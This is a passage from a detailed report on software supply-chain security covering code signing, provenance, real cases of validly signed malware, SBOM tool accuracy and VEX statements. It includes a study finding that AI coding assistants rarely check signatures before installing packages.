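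The share for all packages must be lower, because some rebuilds never finished and the test left out packages with no link to a public repository. Depending on the registry, between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link. The most common obstacle was finding the right commit, which provenance identifies. Packages with provenance did better, but Solarin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the habits of the projects that publish it. Still, the method verified about twice as many packages as OSS Rebuild, Google's rebuilding service, and needed no human help. A successful rebuild shows that the package matches its source code, so rebuilding would not catch malicious code that Ruth had merged by mistake.

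### How far machine signing has spread

Rekor took most of 2021 to reach its first million entries, according to Sigstore's *Celebrating 1,000,000 entries in Rekor*. Sigstore's *Client statistics* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the logs were gaining about 20 million entries a week, or roughly 33 every second. But most of these came from a few automated programs, so the volume shows that the system can handle heavy traffic, not that most developers use it.

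Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, began using Sigstore-signed attestations in May 2024, followed by PyPI in November 2024 and Maven Central, a registry for Java, in January 2025. The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on which packages one counts. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four registries they studied. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had provenance on at least one release. The samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and one of them favours projects that publish often, which are more likely to have automated publishing. Both results can be right because registries hold huge numbers of packages that nobody has updated for years.

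Cost does not seem to be the obstacle. Sigstore's announcement of Rekor v2 gives no dollar figure for running the log, but the redesign reduces storage costs, lets ordinary web caches serve most read requests, and handles new entries in batches, which adds a delay of a few seconds. Sigstore said in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that it planned no additional funding requests. At an assumed three kilobytes each, the entries added in a year at the 2025 rate, about a billion, would take up three terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Staff and reliable servers surely cost far more than the storage, and Sigstore keeps a team on call to meet a target of 99.5% availability. But little of that cost grows with each signature, so a tenfold increase in AI-written releases would require far less than ten times the staff.

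### Who checks the signatures

Signatures and provenance protect people only if someone checks them. A registry can check provenance when a project uploads a package, a user can check it when installing the package, and an outside monitor can check it at any time. Nobody knows how often users check. Sigstore can count new log entries, but software can verify a signature almost entirely offline, so even large-scale checking would barely show up in its statistics.

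AI coding assistants increasingly install software themselves. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether they look at this evidence first. Shan registered the full plan before the first trial and chose six research software projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. Each project had nine modified copies. One had no added evidence, and four had one item each: a signature, a provenance attestation, an SBOM or a file declaring the project's official channels. Another had all four items, two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one had contradictory information about the project. Three AI models received the copies with a request to install the software, sometimes with an approval step before each command. Shan scored their behaviour from computer logs, ignoring the assistants' own accounts.

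Before deciding whether to install, the assistant opened some of this evidence in only 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%). No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none could have noticed a wrong issuer. The approval step made no visible difference. A script granted all 4,498 requests, so the trials did not test what a careful person might have refused.

The 0.5% figure understates the rate for better models, because 1,200 of the trials used a small model that typically finished in two steps and never opened any evidence. All nine positive cases came from the 360 trials of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which is still only 2.5%. A smaller test of three more capable models found one case in 194 trials. The test computers had no internet access, and the assistants worked from a local copy instead of a registry, so behaviour in ordinary use could differ. Shan also had no human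 comparison group. Many engineers install packages without opening an attestation, so the assistants may be behaving as most people do.

Shan recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens on every installation whichever model is in use. The study did not test such a program, but the argument is sound. Checking a signature against a fixed policy requires no judgment, so an installer can do it the same way every time, whereas a language model will sometimes skip it.

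Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, and found that they disagreed about how important signing is. Many of the practitioners came through the organising committee of a cloud software conference and its contacts, and all worked in security teams or for companies with security products. Such a group might favour signing more than most engineers do, which makes the disagreement more telling. Major attacks such as SolarWinds, and new standards and regulations, appeared to have little effect on whether their organisations adopted signing.

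One reason may be that, as Kalu and Davis point out, signing helps only if producers sign and users or intermediaries verify, and both have limited incentives to do so. A maintainer has little reason to start signing if nobody will check the signatures. In an earlier count of 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects, Shan found that two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none published an SBOM. An assistant that insisted on a signature would have refused 28 of the 30.

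## When validly signed software was malicious

A user who checks every signature can still install malware. Windows, npm and several versions of Linux have accepted malicious software with valid signatures. The cryptography worked in these cases, since each file was exactly the one that somebody had signed with the right key, but something else that people infer from a signature was false. A thief was using the key, the certificate named a company that had never applied for it, the build had added something to the source code, or the signer was dishonest or had not looked at what they were signing.

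A mandatory human signature would have stopped some of these attacks. It would have worked best against releases nobody at the project expected, because the person asked to sign could have refused without understanding any code.

### Stolen keys

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran. Its drivers, low-level programs that let Windows work with hardware, carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. The attackers had stolen both companies' keys, as Kim, Kwon and Dumitras recount in *Certified Malware* (2017).

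One of the companies, Realtek, signed genuine software with its certificate both before and after the attack. When the abuse was discovered, the certificate authority revoked the certificate from the date the malware was signed. This also invalidated the genuine programs that Realtek had signed after that date.

A Realtek rule requiring a manager to approve every driver wouldn't have helped, because the thieves could bypass Realtek's approval process. Windows would have had to require a second signature, made at release by a named person whose key was on a separate device. The thieves would then have had to steal that key too, or persuade its holder to sign a driver that Realtek had never written.

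Stuxnet was not unusual in carrying valid signatures. Kim and colleagues searched antivirus records from the security company Symantec for signed malware, counting a file only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. They found 189 malicious files with signatures that matched the files, which attackers had made with 111 certificates. The keys to 72 of these certificates were probably stolen. The researchers wrote to 23 of the affected publishers and got eight replies. Five had not known about the abuse, and one explained that all its developers had access to the machines that held the keys.

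### Certificates obtained by deceit

An attacker can also apply for a certificate under a false name. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files for *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Many of the signatures would fail Windows' check, but attackers had used 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities to sign outright malware, not counting adware and other unwanted programs.

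| How the attacker got a valid signature | Certificates in Kim and colleagues | Certificates in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the publisher's key or used its machines | 75 | 238 |
| Posed as a real company or person | 22 | 184 |
| Used a shell company or a made-up identity | 5 | 114 |
| Unknown | 9 | 11,261 |
| Total | 111 | 11,797 |

Where the cause is known, theft and misuse of the publisher's machines account for about three-quarters of the certificates in the older study and under half in the newer one. The comparison is weak because Kim and colleagues inferred theft when a certificate had signed both harmless and malicious files, while Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates and could classify fewer than 5% of the certificates. The drop may still be real, since criminals who can buy certificates have less need to steal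 them, and *Issued for Abuse* (2018) studied a black market in code-signing certificates.

A human signature from the publisher gives no protection in these cases, because the publisher is the attacker. The person who approves applications at the certificate authority could have helped. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, that person would have had to question why a Korean delivery company wanted to sign software.

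Zhao and colleagues describe another case, in which Sectigo, a large certificate authority, revoked two certificates that an attacker had used for malware, then issued the same attacker 16 more under fake identities. It eventually revoked seven of those. To prevent this, whoever checked the applications would have had to recognise a returning customer. Attackers often reapply with a slightly altered company name, and software that compares names would probably catch more of these applications than a clerk would.

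### A build altered before signing

In 2020 SolarWinds sent out updates to Orion, its network-management program, that contained a back door. SolarWinds had signed the updates with its own key. Intruders had planted a program in its build system that swapped in a malicious source file while Orion was compiling, so the code in the repository stayed clean. As many as 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door that December while investigating a breach of its own network.

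Kim and colleagues traced an older and cruder example, a virus called Induc that infected programmers' computers and added itself to whatever they compiled. Some of the programmers then signed the infected software. The virus appeared on 93,016 computers, of which only 180 were used for compiling.

No reviewer of Orion's source code could have noticed the back door, because it was added during the build. A human signature could have helped only between the build and the release, and only if the signer had evidence that reading the code can't provide, such as the result of an independent rebuild. Software has to compare the two builds, but a person can refuse to sign without the result.

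### A maintainer acting in bad faith

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. One volunteer maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes and gradually became a co-maintainer, while other accounts, possibly belonging to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden back door and signed the release files.

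This case complicates the argument for requiring more human signatures, because a person had signed the malicious software. The key belonged to the account, which the project had authorized to publish. The signer lied about the contents, and nobody has publicly established who they were.

Two-party review, the rule that two trusted people must agree to a change, could have stopped the release if the second person had been independent and thorough. That person would have had to notice that the release files differed from the public source code and that some of the project's test data was part of the back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, instead found the back door by investigating why remote logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second longer than they should have. By then the affected versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux. It would be unwise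 to design a signing rule that assumes reviewers will be as curious as Freund.

### An authority that signs without examining

Current versions of Windows normally refuse to load a new driver unless Microsoft has signed it. In December 2022 Microsoft acknowledged that it had signed malicious drivers submitted by several accounts in its hardware developer programme. Attackers who had already broken into a computer could use these drivers to shut down its security software. Microsoft suspended the accounts.

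Mandiant, one of the security firms that had reported the problem, found that the drivers had gone through attestation signing. In this process, the developer vouches for the driver and Microsoft signs it without requiring the results of its full hardware tests, so people who trust the driver because of Microsoft's signature are relying largely on the developer's word.

An employee who clicked "sign" on each submission would have added only a name. To stop these drivers, the employee would have had to examine their code before signing and ask why they needed the power to stop other programs. Such mistakes may be rare. Zhao and colleagues found Microsoft's certificates on malware much less often than Microsoft's share of legitimate software would suggest, and they read this as a possible sign that the company prevents abuse well. That record also makes a Microsoft signature more useful to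 an attacker who gets one.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026), two for each package (Tenable, *CVE-2026-45321*, 2026). All 84 versions had valid provenance.

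The attackers opened a pull request containing code that one of TanStack's automated workflows ran with the repository's own privileges. That code left altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow ran, the planted code took the workflow's short-lived identity token and used it to publish malicious software, so the attackers didn't need a maintainer's password.

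The malware stole credentials and copied itself into other projects, reaching more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana later called in Mandiant, which found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

An outside researcher noticed the TanStack releases within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, and the maintainers marked them as unsafe within the hour. But the maintainers could not delete the files, because npm restricts deletion when other packages depend on a version, so the files stayed available for hours until npm removed them. TanStack acknowledged in its own review, as quoted by devtake, that the project had "no internal alerting."

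Several reports said the packages had valid SLSA Build level 3 attestations. In its analysis of the attack, the SLSA project agreed that the attestations were valid but said they did not meet level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds. At TanStack, one build could plant files for another, and code running inside a build could access the identity used to sign the provenance. Level 3 forbids both. According to SLSA, a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this method of attack.

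SLSA calls the attestations accurate. They listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a GitHub-hosted machine, and the malicious code had run there. A user who compared every field with its expected value would have accepted all 84 versions. The attestations did not show whether TanStack had meant to run that code, and SLSA concedes that no policy applied to an attestation afterwards can make up for that.

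Both workflow runs that published the packages failed because a test step caught a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token. The failures were the one obvious sign of trouble, and the attestations did not include them. The usual tools for checking provenance don't look at whether the run succeeded.

SLSA has an interest in showing that its standard would have worked, but its argument about isolation is hard to fault. Level 3 would still leave two gaps. SLSA doesn't cover the original mistake, which let an outsider's code run with the repository's privileges. And a project on GitHub currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing its own, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

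A human signature at the merge would have come too late, since the pull request did its damage without anyone merging it. A signature at the release would very probably have stopped the attack. The maintainers would have been asked to approve 84 versions that none of them had planned, two for each package, and they could have refused without opening a file. If the planted code had instead altered a release they were expecting, they would have seen the right version number and probably approved it, much as SolarWinds signed the compromised Orion updates.

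### Trusted publishing after TanStack

The TanStack attackers had to trick the release process. In several later attacks, the attackers had permission to use it because they controlled an account that could change or start a project's workflow, and npm's trusted publishing accepts releases from that workflow.

On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages. The packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Red Hat required review for changes to the main branch, and that protection held. But npm checked only the repository and the workflow file's name, not the branch, as BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains. The attackers could therefore publish from unreviewed temporary branches, some of which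 existed for about a second.

The provenance recorded the temporary branch, so a rule like the payroll company's, which accepts only builds from a version tag, would have rejected these packages. BoostSecurity found that neither the registry nor users' usual checks examined the branch field. Projects can restrict publishing to protected branches, but they have to turn the restriction on, and Red Hat apparently had not.

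BoostSecurity also concludes that npm's optional approval step, in which a maintainer confirms each release with a second login factor, would have stopped the attack. That seems right for an automated attack, because the employee would only have had to notice a release they hadn't started. But the account remained active for about nine and a half hours, and BoostSecurity says the attackers may still have been on the employee's computer and able to capture login prompts there, though it has no evidence of this. In that case a separate hardware key would have been much safer than a code typed into the same machine.

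In late August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

On 9 September an intruder spent 105 minutes in the account of the maintainer of another npm package, dforge-mcp. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports the security firm CloudSEK's investigation of the attack. The intruder changed the release workflow to publish without supervision, then used it to release a version containing malware, which was the latest on npm for just under 36 minutes. The provenance correctly identified the intruder's commit. CloudSEK described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key" and found no flaw in GitHub or npm.

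A second reviewer would have had to notice that a three-line change let any update to the main branch start a release. Somebody who knows the workflow could reasonably be expected to notice that, but many small packages have only one maintainer. Approving the release itself would have been easier to get right, provided the maintainer did so on a device that the intruder didn't control.

In October the weakness was in npm's own design. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages that a stranger could have taken over without stealing anything. Npm identified a trusted repository by its name, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and inherit the right to publish. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it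 in the identity token, but npm didn't check that number.

Bloom demonstrated the flaw on its own package. The resulting release had valid provenance naming the new repository, so a user whose policy listed only the old name would have accepted it. Bloom reported the problem in June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Under the new rules, a publishing arrangement expires after 48 hours if nobody uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement did not make clear whether this also covers arrangements used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

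A maintainer's signature on the original arrangement would not have helped, because the arrangement was correct when they made it and the name only later came to refer to something else. Here too, having an existing maintainer approve each release would have worked. The maintainer would only have had to notice that a release came from a repository they had abandoned.

### Better keys, builds and alerts

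Certificate authorities have responded to key theft by requiring publishers to keep private keys on a USB token or similar device, which signs files without releasing the key. Guidelines announced at the end of 2016 included this requirement, but Kim and colleagues found that only one of the ten most popular authorities followed them. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for certificate authorities, made such devices compulsory for new code-signing certificates in June 2023.

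Now that signing keys are kept on hardware such as USB tokens, a thief can't simply copy the key file and sign malware on another computer. But malware on the publisher's computer may still be able to sign files using a connected token, and an applicant with a false identity can use a token too.

The Forum has also cut the maximum lifetime of new code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. This limits how long a stolen key can sign new malware. It will probably do little about certificates obtained by deceit, because 84% of those in Zhao and colleagues' data already lasted about a year, compared with 29% of the certificates on harmless software. One-year certificates are cheaper, and attackers expect to lose them soon.

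Malware that was signed and timestamped before a certificate expired can still pass as validly signed, so the certificate authority has to revoke the certificate. Authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware. They may no longer be able to revoke 39% of the rest, usually because their own certificates, which they need to announce revocations, have expired. Some revocations also fail because the authority sets the starting date too late, which leaves signatures on earlier malware valid. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) had described this problem. When Zhao and colleagues finished their study, 91,346 of the malware files in it still passed Microsoft's signature check.

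npm has gone much further in shortening the life of its credentials. Upload tokens now last seven days by default and 90 at most, according to Socket. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) urged maintainers to replace them with trusted publishing and its short-lived credentials. Still, the TanStack attackers used one of those credentials while the job was running. At Red Hat they had the GitHub access needed to create new ones, so it made little difference how quickly each one expired.

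Isolated builds would have stopped the TanStack attack, and starting every build on a clean machine might have removed the program that altered Orion. They would not have helped at Red Hat or dforge-mcp, where the attackers had permission to change what went into the build.

GitHub has also made some protections automatic. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) lists the measures GitHub introduced over several months, many of which change default settings (InfoQ, 2026). For example, if the owner of a high-impact npm account changes its email address or logs in with a recovery code, the account becomes read-only for 72 hours. Automatic protections matter because few maintainers will turn on optional ones, as BoostSecurity complains.

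Alerts on unexpected releases would have helped in much the same cases as requiring a person to sign the release. Kim and colleagues suggested in 2017 that signing tools should notify a key's owner of every signature, which might have exposed the thefts at Realtek and elsewhere. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. An alert would have been useless against xz or Orion, because both teams were expecting those releases.

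An alert doesn't hold a release back while someone decides, as an approval does. SLSA estimates that an alert could have cut TanStack's exposure by hours. That looks optimistic, because an outsider raised the alarm within 26 minutes and much of the remaining delay came from getting the files off npm. Software also installs new releases quickly. Bloom estimates that AI agents on a typical developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting dependencies, or about one every two hours. At dforge-mcp, CloudSEK's recommended alert on changes to what triggers a release would have left the maintainer 14 minutes to see it and lock the account before the intruder's workflow could publish.

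## Software bills of materials and who vouches for them

After an attack like the one on TanStack, companies have to find out whether any of their programs contain a malicious version. An SBOM, the list of a program's components, is meant to let them check quickly.

In the SBOM for tablewright 4.2, the entry for charguess, the library the agent added, might look like this with simplified field names:

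```
package:
  name: charguess
  version: 1.3.0
  supplier: NOASSERTION
  license: MIT
  sha256: 5e08...b2
  identifier: pkg:pypi/charguess@1.3.0
relationship:
  tablewright 4.2 DEPENDS_ON charguess 1.3.0
```

The identifier is a package URL, which combines the registry, name and version in one line that software can look up in a database of known flaws. Leaving out the version makes the results much less precise. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, looked up setuptools, a common Python package, and found two known flaws for version 77.0.3 but six when they left out the version.

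The hash identifies the exact file, and the licence sets the terms for using it. NOASSERTION marks the supplier as unstated, because the tool couldn't tell who maintains charguess. The last line records that tablewright needs charguess. Any packages that charguess needs would have their own entries and relationship lines.

The example follows SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation. The other widely used format, CycloneDX, comes from the software-security foundation OWASP and holds much the same information under different names. Programs that use different formats don't always work together. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, had to drop one test because one program wrote SPDX and the other could read only CycloneDX.

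The current official guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July with 17 partner agencies. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's signature, the tool that generated it and the stage of the build when it was generated. The guidance creates no new duties, though EU law will require many manufacturers to have an SBOM.

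CISA says a software bill of materials should list every component, however deep in the chain of dependencies, and should mark missing details as unknown or withheld. If a new flaw is found in a component that isn't on the list, a customer should then be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them.

### What a signature on the list shows

CISA defines an SBOM's author as whoever runs the tool that generates it. The Tablewright project is therefore its SBOM's author, even if none of the three maintainers has ever opened the file. As with any signed file, a valid signature shows only where the list came from and that it hasn't been altered. The guidance leaves accuracy and completeness out of scope and suggests checking them by other means, such as a tool that searches the finished program for unlisted components.

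A signature still offers some protection against a dishonest supplier. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who deletes a component from the list after someone finds a flaw in that component, denies having issued the list, or gives regulators and customers different versions. A customer who kept a signed copy can expose the first two tricks, but the supplier could still sign a different list for each audience.

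To prevent that, the supplier in Sorger and colleagues' design computes a commitment, a short value that fixes the list of components without revealing it. The supplier signs the commitment and publishes it in a public log beside the program's hash. A customer can then ask whether a component is on the list and receive a proof of the answer, which they check against the commitment. The supplier doesn't have to disclose the whole list, which attackers could use to choose a weak point. In tests that included more than 43,000 real SBOMs, every step took well under a second.

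The customer wants to know whether *x* is in the program, but *S* contains only what the SBOM tool found. Sorger and colleagues leave threats from that tool out of scope. If the tool had missed charguess, the customer would receive a correct proof that charguess was not in *S*, even though it was in the program.

### How much the tools miss

Recent tests don't support CISA's claim, made in explaining its changes, that quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate."

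Bhuiyan and colleagues generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular repositories in ten programming languages, using GitHub's built-in generator, Microsoft's tool and two open-source tools, Syft and Trivy. For 600 of the repositories they also worked out the actual components, for example by installing each Python project's dependencies and recording what was installed. The table gives the average share of those components that each tool found.

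| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The lists also contained entries that matched nothing in the installed software. On Python projects, even the most precise tool, Microsoft's, had an average precision of only 44.4%. Some of the extra entries may have been real packages that developers use only for testing. Longer lists were not necessarily more accurate. GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's but was less accurate.

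*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) examined why tools disagree by comparing the output of Syft, Trivy and cdxgen with freshly generated lock files for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. For JavaScript, Syft listed 44% of the packages, Trivy 33% and cdxgen 99%. For Rust, the figures were 100%, 84% and 99%.

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from development dependencies, packages that programmers need to build or test a program but don't ship with it. Trivy leaves them out by default. Syft leaves them out for projects that use the npm package manager but includes them for projects that use Yarn or pnpm. Omitting them makes sense in a list of what customers run, but malware in a testing package can still steal a developer's credentials. Prado and colleagues therefore recommend separate lists for development and for deployment.

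Other discrepancies were plain mistakes. Cdxgen skipped any lock file in a folder called "examples," and it listed text from code comments as components, such as "for@license." None of the three tools filled in the supplier field. When a project had no lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a build job could still sign with a valid signature.

An attacker might also be able to hide a component. The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes attacks that manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting differences in how tools read a project's files.

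One problem with software bills of materials is that nobody has settled what counts as a component. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, point out that Germany's cybersecurity agency counts only an executable or archive file, while the EU's definition also covers hardware. They ran five tools that generate these bills on 45 small test projects in six languages. They had put every component in the projects themselves, so they knew what the tools should find. The tools found most packages that a package manager had installed, although Syft and Trivy missed Python packages listed without an exact version. The tools missed most code that was added during the build or while the program was running, and none detected a source file copied from another project. The tests used default settings, so some of the tools could do better with careful configuration.

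### What AI-written code does to the list

An agent can easily copy or rewrite a small library instead of declaring it as a dependency. Suppose Ruth's agent had copied the main function of charguess into tablewright, or had written a nearly identical one from what its model learned in training. The SBOM would have no entry for charguess. If someone later found a flaw in that function, the payroll company could search the SBOM for charguess, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that tablewright was unaffected. CISA says a customer should be able to draw that kind of conclusion from an SBOM.

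People copy code too. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry analysis of 211 million lines on GitHub that classed 12.3% of the lines from 2024 as copy-pasted. The share may grow as agents make rewriting easier, though the tests of SBOM tools did not measure this. Rewriting also has a security benefit, because tablewright would no longer be exposed to a malicious new release of charguess.

In a footnote, CISA treats copied code as a dependency and suggests listing it as if the project had made its own version of the original library. This requires knowing where the code came from. An agent that copies a file can record the source, but when a model reproduces a function from its training data, there may be no record of the source.

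Language models also sometimes invent package names. If the agent put an invented name in tablewright's requirements, installation would normally fail and Ruth would notice. But an SBOM tool that reads the requirements without installing anything could still list the package. Cdxgen worked this way on Rust projects without lock files in Prado and colleagues' tests. It would be worse if an attacker had registered the name first, because installation would succeed and the SBOM would correctly list a malicious package that looked like any other dependency.

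Even a perfect list would not show how a component got into the software. Kainan and Hershman note that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX records which agent session introduced a change, which model and tools it used, or whether a person reviewed it. The entry for charguess would look the same even if Ruth had spent a day comparing libraries.

### AI bills of materials

People use the term "AI bill of materials" for two different records. One lists the parts of an AI system. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published voluntary minimum elements for such a list, as CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reported. They cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences. If the payroll company added a chatbot to its program, this list would include the model and its provider. It would add nothing for tablewright,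 which contains no AI model even though an AI system wrote part of its code.

The other kind records how AI took part in making the software. The TODO Group, which brings together companies' open-source offices, has been discussing a record of the model, its instructions, the checks the code passed and the people who approved it. The group says the scope and terminology are still undecided. OpenFab, an experimental project, already produces such a record. It turns a written request into code, runs checks and signs a record of the process. It can also require several people to approve a change before it is merged.

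This kind of record could fill the gap Kainan and Hershman describe, provided it is tied to a particular change. In their view, just naming a model describes what went into the software but not the process that produced it.

The record of AI involvement is harder to check than a component list. Anyone who has tablewright's package can check its component list by running a second SBOM tool on it. But as the TODO Group observes, the same prompt may produce different code the next time, so rerunning it can't confirm which model wrote a line. The development system has to record this as the work happens, and everyone else has to trust that system.

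### VEX statements

Suppose a researcher reports that a specially made file can crash charguess 1.3.0. Security scanners find charguess in the payroll program's SBOM and raise an alert, although tablewright may never call the faulty function. A VEX statement (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) lets a supplier tell customers whether a known flaw affects its product. Chainguard's *What is OpenVEX* describes a common format for these statements, which link a product and a flaw to one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Ruth's statement might look like this in simplified form:

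```
author: Ruth, tablewright maintainer
product: pkg:pypi/tablewright@4.2
vulnerability: charguess crash
status: not_affected
justification: vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path
```

CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) lists five standard reasons for declaring a product "not affected" by a vulnerability. The component may be absent, the faulty code may be absent, the code may never run, an attacker may be unable to control it, or the product may already have protections that block the attack. CISA describes all five as assertions by the document's author, who may be the supplier or anyone else.

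Customers act on these assertions. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, gives a finding medium severity if its VEX status is "affected." It treats findings with other statuses as informational, because those statuses are meant to suppress alerts. A mistaken "not affected" can therefore hide a real flaw.

Security teams need a way to dismiss alerts, because most of them are false alarms. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 cases in which a real project used a package with a known flaw, and found that the flaw did not affect the project in 53 of them (70.7%). Five people with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases, spending about 30 minutes on each.

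Even these specialists often disagreed at first. When all five labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed their criteria and divided up further cases. A second annotator confirmed 88.3% of the initial labels, and the rest needed discussion. The true rate of disagreement could be higher, since reviewers who can see a colleague's label may be inclined to accept it.

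Shi and colleagues also gave the cases to AI agents. GPT-5.5 got 89.3% of the verdicts right at a cost of about $1.08 per case, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.4% right at about $0.60. These scores are somewhat less impressive than they look, because answering "not affected" every time would have scored 70.7%. The most serious mistake is to clear a product that has the flaw, which GPT-5.5 did in about 27% of the affected cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 12%. Newer models probably do better, but these rates are rough because the test included only 22 affected projects.

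Some of the disagreements came from the question itself. Shi and colleagues examined five cases in which GPT-5.5 gave a different reason from the annotators, and in four of them both reasons were defensible. The default settings kept the faulty code from running, but a user could have switched it on. A bare "not affected" statement could mislead that user, so it should also specify the settings to which it applies.

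A file in VEX format doesn't show that anyone considered such questions. Churakova and colleagues ran seven tools that generate these files on 48 containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The tools reported between 191 and 18,680 flaws in total. The researchers measured how far two tools' findings, *A* and *B*, overlapped:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

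The most similar pair of tools scored 0.69, and some pairs had nothing in common. The tools mainly matched component lists against databases of known flaws, and their agreement depended most on which database they used. Deciding whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a particular product takes a further step.

### Whether a person should sign

Requiring a person to sign every component list would add little, because nobody can reliably notice one missing entry among several hundred. A second tool can easily examine the same package. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that the more consistent tools were generally also more accurate, so comparing two lists is a useful check, though it won't reveal components that both tools miss, such as copied code. For most lists, a machine attestation that names the tool, its version and the package it examined should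 be enough.

There is still a case for making somebody answerable for the list. A person has to decide whether it covers development dependencies and how the project records copied code, and a supplier that must answer for omissions has a reason to choose a better tool. An organisation could meet both needs by signing a description of how it makes its lists, then signing again when the method changes. The payroll company would then sign once for hundreds of releases. A developer who knowingly copies code can record the source in the change itself.

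The argument for a named person is much stronger with VEX. "Not affected" tells customers that they can leave a known flaw unpatched, and many of them can't check this because they don't have the source code. But not every VEX statement involves a judgement:

| Statement | How others can check it | Should a person sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected, or under investigation | Often they can't, but a false alarm mostly costs extra work | No |
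| Fixed | Compare versions and test the fix | Usually not |
| Not affected because the component or faulty code is absent | Search the finished program | Only if the search is inconclusive |
| Not affected because the code never runs, an attacker can't control it, or other protections block the attack | Trace how the program uses the code and which settings apply | Yes |

For statements in the last row, the signer should record which parts of the code they examined and which settings they assumed. An AI agent can do the first pass and write out the path it traced for the signer to check. Without that help, a company with 40 such alerts a month would need 20 hours of a specialist's time, at half an hour per alert.

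A signed judgement can also go out of date. In tablewright 4.3, an agent might add a call to the function that version 4.2 never used. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023) provides for an update time on each statement, but a recent date doesn't prove that anyone looked again. It would be safer to tie Ruth's signature to version 4.2 and have software compare the relevant code and settings at each release. If nothing relevant has changed, a machine attestation can record that and refer to her original judgement. If something has changed, she needs to look again before anyone tells customers that version 4.3 is safe.

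## Where people approve changes, releases and deployments today

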